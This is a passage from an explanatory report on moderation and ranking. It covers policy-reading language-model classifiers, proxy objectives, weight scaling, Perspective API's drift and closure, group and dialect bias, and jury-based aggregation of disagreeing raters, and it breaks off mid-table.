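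People who wrote prompts could see which prompt had removed a comment, but they often couldn't tell why. One participant's filter deleted the comment "Jessica is the best". Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still didn't remove it. The model also applied descriptions more broadly than people intended. It had trouble distinguishing mild attacks, such as calling someone a fool, from seriously harmful ones, and threats from harmless uses of "shoot" or "kill".

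Participants also made the problem worse because they tended to add new kinds of unwanted content instead of narrowing their existing descriptions, which took more thought. Adding categories catches more comments but doesn't prevent harmless ones from being caught, and precision levelled off or fell. Many eventually made their prompts resemble the other methods by listing forbidden words or pasting in misjudged comments.

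Newer models should make fewer odd mistakes like the one about Jessica. But they will still have difficulty separating mild insults from serious ones, because only the rule's author knows where the boundary is until the author describes it.

### Writing rules on a map of cases

Describing a boundary is easier with many real cases in view. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called Policy Projector. The tool is for people who decide how a language model should behave, so its cases are a model's answers to users, not social media posts, but the same method could work for posts.

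Policy Projector plots each case as a dot on a map, with cases of similar meaning close together. A rule writer who notices a cluster that no rule covers can turn it into a concept by giving it a name, a definition and some examples. A language model then looks for other cases that fit the concept. In the paper's example, the writer defines "disputed territories", sees that some of the matches concern historical conflicts, and narrows the definition to current ones. The writer then combines concepts into if-then rules that block an answer, rewrite it or add a warning.

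The runner could define the concepts "remark about weight", "insulting" and "about the writer's own body", and remove any comment that fits the first two but not the third. If the filter deleted a harmless comment, she could check which concept it had misapplied. Wang and colleagues' participants could not break a description into parts like this.

Twelve Apple employees who worked on AI safety tested the tool in hour-long sessions. They wrote rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages, using 400 deliberately problematic messages. Together they produced 24 policies and defined 31 concepts of their own. One participant wrote a rule to show threats with a warning instead of blocking them, because the recipient may need to know about them. All 12 found it easier to spot gaps in a policy with the tool than in their normal work.

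The participants were experienced, and all worked for one company. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure the quality of the policies, so it shows that experts liked the tool but not that ordinary moderators would write better rules with it.

Even the experts had trouble with logic, because the version they used could join conditions only with "and". The participant who wrote the rule about threats wanted it to cover messages with any of several kinds of violence, but could only write a rule that required all of them at once, which would miss most of the intended messages. The researchers later added "or" and "not".

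In a check of ten of the participants' concepts, the language model found 99.2% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but only 67.2% of the cases it picked out belonged. That suits an author who reviews the matches, but if a filter deleted comments with the same precision, about a third of its deletions would be mistakes.

### Models that apply the customer's policy

Policy-reading models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, apply a written policy directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends them for harms that are new, fast-changing or subtle, and for cases where a developer has too few examples to train a classifier. A gaming forum, for instance, could write its own policy on posts about cheating.

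The larger model's published accuracy of 46.3% understates how well it applies individual policies, because the test gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one (OpenAI, *Technical Report*, 2025). A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, independently of the others, would score only 48%. The smaller model scored 43.6%, and the internal tool on which OpenAI based both models scored 52.2%. On two public sets of texts, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%.

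The models do worse than well-trained classifiers on some complex tasks, and they are slow and need a lot of computing power. OpenAI reduces the delay and computation in its own systems by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model examines. A forum that did the same would need to check those classifiers too, because the policy has no effect on posts that never reach the slower model. The models also write out their reasoning, which can help someone writing a policy find a fault in it. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model received.

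*CoPE*, a smaller model that runs on a single consumer-grade graphics card, gives only a yes or no. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained it on policies that contradict one another. A post might break one hate speech policy but not another, so the model could succeed only by reading the policy instead of relying on a general sense of what is offensive. On the researchers' own test, its F1 was 91% for hate speech but only 73% for harassment, the category closest to the runner's problem. The researchers also left out policies that require judging an author's intentions, which often separate a compliment from body shaming.

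Newer models of this kind are mainly faster or more flexible. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that can either give a quick verdict or reason through a custom policy first. PolicyLM, which Ponak and colleagues introduced in October 2026, scores a text on several categories at once and is fast enough for live chat. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), from Zentropi, the company behind CoPE, reports that CoPE's successor also answers many policy questions in a single pass.

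Most of these accuracy figures come from the models' makers. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test. The researchers rated 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand under Bluesky's policy, then gave the policy to a range of models, most of them general-purpose. On 1,000 posts chosen at random, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. Only 27 of these posts (2.7%) broke the rules. At those rates, the model would catch about 18 of the violations, miss nine, and wrongly flag about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but caught only 12% of the violations. All these figures are rough because the sample contained so few violations.

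Majumdar and colleagues also gave the models past moderation decisions instead of a detailed policy. With typical examples of each violation, Gemini 3.5 did almost as well as with the policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60), but at nearly three times the cost. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review worked much worse, because the models flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. So pasting in the nearest comment that the filter got wrong, as many of Wang and colleagues' participants did, may not be the best way to fix it.

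A model built to accept custom policies may not apply them well to social media. Shieldstral, a safety model trained to work with different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, while the general-purpose model it came from flagged about 10%. The test didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE, which read only text.

### The skill that remains

Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their approach as "turning an ML task into a policy writing task". Policy writing requires no code, but it is a skill most people haven't practised, and much of it consists of foreseeing difficult cases. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only short definitions of each violation, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%.

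An author can also write a policy that leads to wrong decisions without realizing it. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the hate speech policy for Google's ShieldGemma model mentions racial slurs, which leaves it unclear how the model should treat reclaimed slurs that people use among themselves. A better model can't fix this, because the policy doesn't specify which reading the author intended.

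Chakrabarti and colleagues exposed such gaps by having a language model reword a policy without changing its meaning. They labelled a set of posts under both versions and read only the posts whose labels differed. They then clarified the policy and repeated the process until the labels almost always matched. The runner might find that "Nice haircut, did you lose a bet?" gets different labels under "insults about a person's body" and "mockery of someone's physical appearance", and realise that she hadn't decided whether hair counts. The method can't reveal a problem that both versions share, such as a kind of insult that neither mentions.

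She also needs to test the filter on comments she didn't use while writing it. If she keeps changing the prompt until it handles the 20 comments on her screen, she learns little about how it will do on the next 1,000. The test comments should contain a realistic share of insults. Suppose her filter catches 80% of insults and wrongly removes 10% of harmless comments. If 350 of 1,000 comments are insults, it removes 280 insults and 65 harmless comments, so 81% of the comments it removes are insults. If only 27 are insults, it removes about 22 of them and 97 harmless comments, so only 18% of the comments it removes are insults. Wang and colleagues chose their comments so that about half would count as toxic, so a filter that did well in their study might remove mostly harmless comments on a channel with fewer toxic comments.

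People differ over whether that is acceptable. One of Wang and colleagues' participants would rather see some "really crazy" comments than end up in an echo chamber. Another thought it far worse to see something upsetting than to lose a harmless post, since there are always more posts. The second view makes sense for someone's own feed, where nobody else loses anything, but a volunteer who moderated a forum with the same filter would be silencing other people.

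Changing the model can also change how a policy is applied. Majumdar and colleagues found posts that one model labeled rude, citing the policy's definition of rudeness, and another labeled acceptable, citing an exception in the same policy. The two reviewers examining these cases agreed on which decision was better only 40% of the time. A policy's author should therefore rerun the old tests after switching to a newer model, even if the policy hasn't changed.

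A moderator can write the policy for a model like gpt-oss-safeguard but will probably need help installing it and connecting it to the forum. OpenAI's stated audience for the model is mostly engineers and developers, along with technical managers.

### The labour of personal moderation

All this takes time, and most people use social media to relax. Jhaver and colleagues showed their interviewees word filters, an on-off switch for toxic posts, and sliders, and asked how they felt about setting them up. One said that after a day's work "my laziness would come out". Another, who used social media to unwind at lunch, objected, "I'm designing or customizing or engineering and I'm doing this for free". Two thought platforms should pay users for their choices, since the platforms could use those choices to train their own systems.

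Some of the work is unpleasant as well as tedious. To block a slur with a word filter, users have to type it, which one interviewee was very uncomfortable doing. To label comments, they have to read the kind they want to avoid. Prompting has an advantage here, because Wang and colleagues' participants read fewer than half as many comments with it as with either of the other tools.

Users also expect more from filters they have put effort into. One of Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees said that the more time she spent curating her feed, the more it irritated her when something unwanted got through. Others hesitated to filter much because they feared missing something important. A woman who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threatening posts because they might alert her to danger offline. An Apple employee had the same reason for writing the rule that shows threats with a warning.

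Still, many interviewees were willing to do some of this work, because they doubted that one set of rules could suit everyone. In a survey of 983 American adults that Jhaver and colleagues cite, 52.4% preferred a personal setting to the platform's default for handling hate speech. Most of the interviewees' suggestions would let people share the work. For example, one interviewee wanted ready-made lists of offensive terms and a way to see which words her friends had blocked. Most interviewees also thought platforms should remove the worst material for everyone, and two pointed out that children and people with few technical skills may be unable to set up filters themselves.

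## What is lost between a judgement and a trainable objective?

A moderator may know exactly which comments should go and still end up with a filter that removes the wrong ones, because the filter works from a number that may not fully capture the moderator's judgement. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper on evaluating recommender systems, describes how people usually turn a judgement into a number. They start with a value, such as wanting music to be useful to them. They turn it into a more specific goal, such as accurate and varied recommendations, and then into a metric that software can calculate. Either step can lose part of the original judgement. More can be lost once the metric is in use, because it competes with other metrics and people react to it.

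### A proxy can be easy to predict and still be wrong

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of possible child abuse for the workers who review them. No record contains a child's risk of maltreatment, so the developers used two recorded events instead, whether the child later went into foster care and whether someone referred the child again after the agency had screened out a report. The workers objected that these events reflect severe, long-term maltreatment, while their priority was immediate danger. They rejected the tool's advice when they saw this mismatch.

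*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025) uses this case to distinguish "predicting the right proxy" from "predicting the proxy right". A more accurate model would not have satisfied the workers, because it would still have predicted foster care.

Choosing the right proxy depends on construct validity, which is how well evidence and argument support the claim that a measurement captures the concept it is named after. A bathroom scale that gives the same reading every morning is reliable but a poor measure of fitness. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) also distinguishes content validity, which is whether a measure covers every part of the concept. The codebook for antidemocratic attitudes was reliable, but its content validity was weaker because it had no rating for a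 calm proposal to defy the courts.

Perspective API had problems with both its definition and its ratings. Jigsaw's definition assumes that toxic comments make people leave a discussion, but in their history of the service, Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive people away, whereas the raters' instructions accepted either. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away is therefore not toxic under the definition, but raters could label it toxic, and the classifier would learn from that label.

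Researchers then used Perspective's scores to measure other things, including political incivility. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 against human ratings of incivility.

### Accuracy figures can pull people towards the wrong proxy

Guo and colleagues tested how people choose a proxy when software helps them. Their 20 participants, all students with some training in machine learning, had to define what it meant for the pandemic to have harmed a student's academic performance or social and emotional life. They built each definition from 52 possible components in a survey. For example, they could count a student as harmed if the student said their work had got worse or that they worried about their mental health all the time. A model then predicted which students met the definition from their other survey answers.

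Each participant used two versions of the software. In the "relevance first" version, they picked ingredients that seemed relevant and then saw how well the model could predict the result. In the "performance first" version, they chose among changes to the definition that the software proposed and ranked by how well the model could predict the result.

| | Relevance first | Performance first |
|---|---|---|
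| How well the model predicted the final proxy (F1) | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| Share of relevant themes the proxy covered | 57% | 45% |
| Ease of reaching a satisfying proxy, 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

When the software led, participants produced definitions that were easier to predict but left out more of what they were supposed to measure. Participants also found it easier to reach a result that satisfied them. They tended to choose high-scoring options in both versions, and the ranked list offered them more of these. The researchers had expected them to reject irrelevant suggestions. Guo and colleagues suggest that accuracy influenced participants more than relevance because accuracy was shown as a number, while relevance was a matter of opinion.

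With the software, participants made about ten revisions in 15 minutes, which might take a team months in ordinary practice. But the participants were students who played both the expert and the data scientist, and the researchers judged relevance from the participants' own pooled opinions. A child welfare worker with years of experience might be less swayed by a good accuracy figure than the students were, or might defer to it because it looks technical.

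Platforms that rank feeds are also tempted to choose objectives that are easy to predict. They find users' survey answers hard to predict, so those answers are an unattractive target even if they match what people value. An expert can guard against this by writing down what the objective must cover before seeing how well a model predicts it.

### A wish has to say what it would give up

Even with a good proxy, an expert has to ask for a change that the ranker can make. For *Orbit*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) spent five months with a 50-person team responsible for ranking products on sale. Product managers and other less technical colleagues knew the products and customers well and often suggested improvements. But they had only a vague idea of what the ranker was designed to maximise, so they didn't know whether their suggestions were possible or what trade-offs they would involve.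 Understanding a suggestion and working it into the ranker typically took weeks of discussion.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites research by Dokoupil and Peska, who found that users' ideas of a recommender's objectives differ substantially from what it optimises.

Yang and colleagues address this by making the objectives themselves the shared language. Their software, Orbit, displays each objective with its definition and weight. When someone changes a weight, Orbit shows the old and new rankings side by side, with a chart of how much each objective contributed to an item's position.

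In the paper's example, a product manager notices that a search for "30 quart coolers" brings up coolers of other sizes. Orbit displays the current formula:

score = 3 × click + 2 × purchase + 0.2 × exact purchase + 0.3 × popular purchase

"Exact purchase" counts purchases of items that match the search exactly. The manager suspects its weight is too small and can now say so, instead of reporting only that the results are bad. An engineer raises the weight to 1.5, and the wrong sizes drop down the list. But across all searches, the ranker gets worse at putting items people buy near the top, because people who type vague searches often buy related products. The engineer then adds an objective that rewards exact matches only when the search mentions a quantity. The manager was right about coolers, but the original request didn't specify which searches it covered.

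Twelve practitioners tested Orbit against their usual programming notebooks, doing one 25-minute task in each. On average, they explored 10.8 different trade-offs with Orbit and 3.8 in the notebooks. They also averaged 12.4 checks beyond the standard figures and the example they had been given when using Orbit, compared with 0.6 in the notebooks.

All twelve participants had experience in machine learning and already worked on product ranking, so the study didn't test whether a product manager could use Orbit. It also didn't measure whether the resulting rankings were better. Yang and colleagues argue that no single measure of "better" exists when people disagree about priorities, and they treat wider exploration as a sign of more careful thought. That assumption is reasonable for engineers, but someone who doesn't understand the trade-offs could explore many of them and still choose badly.

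### What does a weight of 0.1 mean?

A formula on the screen helps only if its author knows what the weights do. Suppose a feed ranks posts by this formula:

score = engagement − weight × hostility

Suppose a feed's objective combines engagement, a predicted probability, with hostility, a total from 8 to 24 as in the codebook for antidemocratic attitudes. A political scientist and an engineer agree on a weight of 0.1 for hostility. The engineer later tidies up the system by converting hostility to a scale from 0 to 1, subtracting 8 and dividing by 16, but leaves the weight at 0.1, so a given difference in hostility changes a post's score by only one-sixteenth as much as before.

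| | Engagement | Hostility, 8 to 24 | Score | Hostility, 0 to 1 | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post P | 0.60 | 20 | −1.40 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
| Post Q | 0.40 | 10 | −0.60 | 0.125 | 0.3875 |

The change moves the hostile post P above the calmer post Q, even though the posts, predictions and weight stay the same. On the old scale P is 10 points more hostile than Q, so any weight above 0.02 cancels P's lead of 0.20 in engagement. On the new scale the difference is only 0.625, so the weight has to exceed 0.32. To preserve the original ranking, the engineer would have had to multiply the weight by 16, to 1.6, so an author can't know what a weight means without knowing the scale.

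Putting every score on the same scale doesn't fully solve this, because the scores may be spread differently. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) describes a project that turned news editors' values into criteria for rating articles. The editors gave 55% of articles a zero for diversity, while their ratings for in-depth analysis were much more evenly spread. If both criteria had the same weight, the diversity ratings would not separate the many articles with a zero, so the order of those articles would depend largely on their ratings for depth.

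A score's scale can also shift while the formula stays the same. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* points out that popularity scores based on total interactions grow as interactions accumulate, so a fixed weight on popularity gradually counts for more. Scores can also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Any fixed weight on toxicity would penalise the English insult almost ten times as much.

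Authors could avoid the scale by choosing between pairs of posts. If someone would rather see Q above P, the engineer learns that the weight must be above 0.02 on the old scale or 0.32 on the new one, and further pairs would narrow the range. The method gets harder as the number of terms grows. People similarly found it harder to recognise a feed built from their own settings once they had moved more than one slider.

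### Gaming and drift

Clicks may be a decent sign of interest until creators learn that a ranker rewards clicks. They then write headlines that attract clicks whether or not the article is good, and clicks become a worse measure of interest. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* describes a broader argument, by Wagner and colleagues, that algorithmic systems change the things they are meant to measure. According to Yang and colleagues, YouTube's recommender at first considered only watch time, later added several signals of satisfaction, and more recently added diversity. Whoever writes an objective therefore needs to revisit it.

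The details of a classifier can create loopholes that its users don't know about. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Anyone who discovered this could have evaded it by putting an insult after a few polite sentences, although Hartmann and colleagues don't report that anyone did.

Developers of language models also optimised for Perspective, often without meaning to exploit it. Some used it to filter toxic text out of their training data and then to grade the finished models. Perspective wrongly flagged a disproportionate amount of African-American English, so the filter removed too much of it, and a model could get a better grade by avoiding the dialect. Developers couldn't detect this error from the grades, because Perspective had produced those too.

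Language also changes independently of the ranking. People invent new insults and code words, as they did during the war in Tigray, and a classifier trained on last year's posts won't recognize them. Jigsaw retrained Perspective to keep up, but didn't number the versions or publish a list of changes. When researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used collection of text for testing language models, with Perspective, about 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had gone the other way. Rescoring cut the number of toxic prompts by 49% and changed the ranking of 37 language models on a standard test.

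A forum that used the same threshold throughout could have started keeping comments it used to remove, without anyone there deciding to. Updating a classifier is still better than letting it become outdated, but its users need to know when it happens. They can also save a few hundred posts that people have rated and rescore them regularly to check whether the classifier has changed.

### Does a language model use the author's definition?

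Language models are replacing classifiers like Perspective partly because users can write their own definitions of what to detect. That advantage disappears if a model's labels follow the meaning it learned in training instead of the user's definition.

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three models label the same texts several times, either swapping one published definition for a competing one or rewording a definition while keeping its rules. They tested six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. Swapping definitions changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the model and the concept, while rewording changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. Swapping always had the larger effect on average, which is good evidence that the models were using the definitions they were given.

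The choice of definition can greatly change what a model counts as a protest. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 8.8% of 3,249 texts as protests under the strictest definition and 72.0% under the loosest. The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary collection, because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases. About a dozen people outside a high school, for example, are a protest if the minimum is three participants, but not if it is 50. A ranking objective that promotes or demotes "protest" posts would produce quite different feeds depending on which definition its author picked.

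Competing definitions changed fewer of the labels for hate speech, only 2.9% to 5.0%, but hate speech was also rare in these texts. Of 600 comments, Sonnet labelled about 4 as hate speech under one definition and about 20 under another. Rewording a definition changed about half as many labels as switching to a different one, so an author who improves the style of a hate speech policy may change which posts it removes.

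Sonnet received texts in batches of up to 50. When it labelled claims as fake news or not, it also sometimes mistakenly gave a whole batch the same label. When the researchers reran one of these batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a harder test and got a less encouraging result. They swapped definitions between labels, so the label "rally", for example, might come with the definition of another kind of event. On news reports about protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for only 10.8% of texts and the labels' original meanings for 55.8%. Further training on human ratings improved ordinary accuracy but didn't reliably make models follow the supplied definitions.

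The two results are compatible because Mishra and colleagues mostly used small, older models and gave words meanings that nobody would expect, whereas Mamaev and colleagues used newer models and definitions that all fitted the name of the concept. The risk is probably greatest when an author uses a familiar word in an unusual sense. If a forum's policy defines "harassment" to include repeated friendly messages, a model may still apply the everyday meaning. Examples can help, since the models in Mishra and colleagues' study followed the new definitions much more often when the rated examples in the prompt matched them.

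*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also finds that wording matters. Rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, although replacing words with synonyms made little difference. The choice of model can matter as much. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) repeats a study of how Russian state media assign credit and blame for economic news, using several language models as raters, and finds that different models lead to opposing conclusions.

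This flexibility lets authors get the answer they want. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a researcher with a free choice of model and prompt could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases and a correct one in 98.9%. Someone designing a feed could try prompts until posts they dislike rank at the bottom, just as a platform can try survey wordings until one suits it. It would help to settle the model and the wording on one set of posts and publish the results on another.

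### Unequal treatment of groups, dialects and parties

A rater can be accurate overall and still apply a different standard to one group. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. Four language models each scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences they caught and the share of harmless ones they left alone. Yet one of them, Hy4 Preview, missed 32 of 325 hateful sentences when they were about women, and an average of about five when the same sentences were about one of the other six groups. A second model had a gap about half as large.

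The models' written reasons suggest what went wrong. When a sentence attacked another group, the reasons usually included the group's protected status. When the same sentence attacked women, the reasons often described it as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. Hy4 Preview's reasons followed this pattern for 22 of 30 sentences, though such reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

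Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. One model also started to miss hateful sentences about immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention. Listing protected groups in a policy may therefore weaken protection for any group left off the list, without improving it for those on it. A policy author can check for this by changing only the group in a few dozen test posts.

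Dialect can also affect scores. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that an open toxicity classifier scored African-American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. At that ratio, if a comment in standard American English scores 0.3, a similar one in African-American English scores 0.54. A forum that removes comments that score above 0.5 would remove only the second, although its rule doesn't mention dialect.

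Some of the loss comes from the people who rated the training examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research in which raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to call African-American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. It isn't clear how far today's language models share this problem when they apply a written policy. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives an example in which five of six models preferred a standard English continuation of a tweet written in African-American English. A model could have this stylistic preference and still moderate both dialects fairly, though.

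Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) ran a similar test on political statements in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They gave four models 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and varied only the party named in each. Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive about immigration, and naming the far-right Freedom Party made them 15.9 points less likely. Human raters in an earlier experiment had reacted only to these two parties, while the models also reacted to the centre-left and centre-right. The models are now old, but *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a later study with the same kind of effect, in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

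Instructions can also add a slant. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had models answer as people with particular political views. In one of the larger models, left-wing personas flagged 65% of hate speech against Democrats and 56% of hate speech against Republicans, while right-wing personas flagged 49% and 68%.

Models don't always disagree along political lines. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compares partisanship scores from five models, including Grok and GPT-4o, with human ratings of 250 television news segments. Despite reported differences in the models' political leanings, their scores accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in the human ratings. This is encouraging for using models to rate partisanship, but an overall figure like this, or like the accuracy scores in Wang and Song's study, could hide a smaller bias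 against one side.

An author can remove some of these cues by hiding the writer's name and party from the model, but that would make it harder to judge reclaimed slurs. For each objective, someone has to decide which facts about the writer are context and which would only lead to prejudice.

### The closure of Perspective API

Even an author who solves all these problems can lose the tool they rely on. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective API and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The stated reasons are that AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity service has fallen, and Jigsaw wants to work on new challenges.

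A small forum may be able to switch away from Perspective fairly easily. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, people discuss disabling the Perspective plug-in and using general language models instead. One person found that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community, and another replied that this model was already several versions out of date. A forum that switches therefore still depends on a company's release schedule.

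Researchers stand to lose more when Perspective closes, because nobody will be able to rescore old data or check a published result against the model that produced it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can compare new tools with it, but researchers can't use the archive to score new posts or explain past errors. Since Jigsaw didn't document its raters, outsiders can't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw caused Perspective to over-flag African-American English.

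Using Perspective was often reasonable. It was free, it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, and Jigsaw published more about its faults than most competitors do about theirs. But people had little reason to build an alternative to a free service, and Perspective's users had no right to keep a copy.

The available replacements each solve part of the problem. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its 13 categories are fixed and the company can change the underlying model. Other models can be downloaded and given a custom policy. An author who keeps such a model, the exact wording of the policy and a set of rated test posts can continue using the objective after the company stops supporting the model. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people are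 often careless about recording which version of a prompt they used, which would bring back the confusion that Jigsaw's silent updates caused.

Hartmann and colleagues would prefer a successor to Perspective that researchers own together and several institutions fund, so that no single institution can end it by leaving. One precedent is Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues also want the communities affected by the new instrument to help define toxicity, with their disagreements recorded rather than averaged away. They don't estimate what the successor would cost.

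## Whose judgement counts when people disagree?

Some people who audited Perspective API for Lam and colleagues objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it to insult somebody. According to Stanford HAI, others thought the word had no place in their community. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network takes the stricter view. In a passage quoted in Stimpunks' *R-Word*, the network says that the word makes people with intellectual disabilities afraid that others will hurt them, and that nobody should use it "for any reason".

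Suppose a man writes on a forum that children at his school used to call him by this word. The comment stays up under the narrower rule and comes down under the stricter one. A more accurate classifier wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already understand the comment. Somebody has to choose between them, and Lam wants developers to do so explicitly. Most classifiers resolve the disagreement by averaging, often without their developers noticing.

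### What averaging does

Suppose ten people rate how toxic a comment containing the slur is, from 1 to 5. Three of them have an intellectual disability and give it a 5, and the other seven give it a 1. The mean is (3 × 5 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 2.2. If the forum removes comments that score 3 or more, this one stays up. A majority vote gives the same result.

For the mean to reach 3, five of the ten raters would have to come from the targeted group. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of ten people will contain nobody from it about 82% of the time.

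The mean also hides how people disagreed. A comment that eight people rate 2 and two people rate 3 averages 2.2 as well. That comment mildly bothers everyone, while the one with the slur badly upsets three people and doesn't bother the rest. A system that keeps only the mean has to treat the two alike.

Averaging makes sense when disagreement is mostly error, as when people count the cars in a blurry photograph, but much less sense when people sincerely hold different views. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that one toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.73 once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. Keeping each person's rating separate doesn't solve this by itself, because a model trained to match as many ratings as possible still learns the largest group's opinion.

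### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a developer state whose opinions should decide. The developer describes who should fill each seat on an imaginary jury, usually of twelve, such as a Black woman or a conservative. A model predicts how each person who rated the training comments would rate a new one, without that person seeing it. The software then draws 100 juries from these raters to fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

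If people with intellectual disabilities have six of the twelve seats, the comment with the slur gets an average score of 3 and comes down. If they have five, the average is 2.67 and the comment stays up. Because one seat changes the result, the developer can no longer treat it as a neutral fact about the comment.

Gordon and colleagues used the survey of 107,620 comments that had linked experience of harassment to stricter ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions differed from individual people's ratings by 0.90 on average, and the jury model's by 0.61. Of the four racial groups the researchers compared, the standard classifier had the largest error for Black raters, at 1.12. The jury model reduced that error to 0.65.

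A version that was given only each rater's group memberships had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from what the model had learned about individuals. A seat for a woman or a conservative doesn't necessarily add a particular opinion to the jury, since members of a group often disagree with one another. Jury learning handles this disagreement better than a single model of "what women think" would, because it draws real raters from the group.

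The researchers also asked moderators from Reddit and the chat service Discord to design juries for an imaginary platform. The original raters were 74% white. On average, the 16 juries that the researchers could analyse had 2.9 times the original raters' share of non-white people and 31.5 times their share of non-binary people. Ten of the moderators said they had favoured groups the sample comments targeted. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be ones the original raters had disagreed about.

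Some of that 13.6% may be unrelated to who was on the jury. The jury model also predicted the average rating from a comment's actual raters more accurately, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, so it would probably have changed some decisions even with the original mix of raters. A fairer test would use the same model with both the old jury and the new one.

A jury's makeup can also vary with the subject. In one of the paper's examples, six seats go to women when a post mentions #MeToo. A forum could reserve seats for people with intellectual disabilities when a comment is about disability. But people would disagree about which groups deserve the extra seats on a subject such as abortion.

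The developer can seat only people who are in the data, which may include few or no raters with intellectual disabilities. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because the data contained too few people with the requested combination of identities. The jurors also can't talk to each other, so one who recognises a coded insult can't explain it to the rest, as the experts on the war in Tigray could. A developer can also fill a jury with racists. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries. They also warn that a platform might blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for.

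### Letting people's own models vote

In jury learning, the developer chooses the jury. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) gave more of the decision to the people concerned. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors such as grocery shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched each donation to a recipient by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly but worried that this would mean longer drives.

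The researchers built 23 models, each representing the views of one staff member, donor, volunteer or employee of a recipient organisation. Participants chose between two imaginary recipients 40 to 50 times, and software estimated from these choices how much weight they gave to distance, poverty and other factors. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. When they picked the model that represented them better, ten chose the one learned from their choices and five chose their own rule.

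How people were asked could change their answers. Lee and colleagues describe a charity employee who favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules but put more weight on travel time when she compared cases. She chose the model based on her comparisons as closer to what mattered in practice. Someone who wanted the charity to be more ambitious might have preferred the model based on her rules, which also reflected her own views.

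When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third none. The table shows how the rule would work if five forum members voted on what to do about the slur.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Allow every use | Remove insults | Remove every use |
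| 2 | Remove insults | Remove every use | Allow every use |

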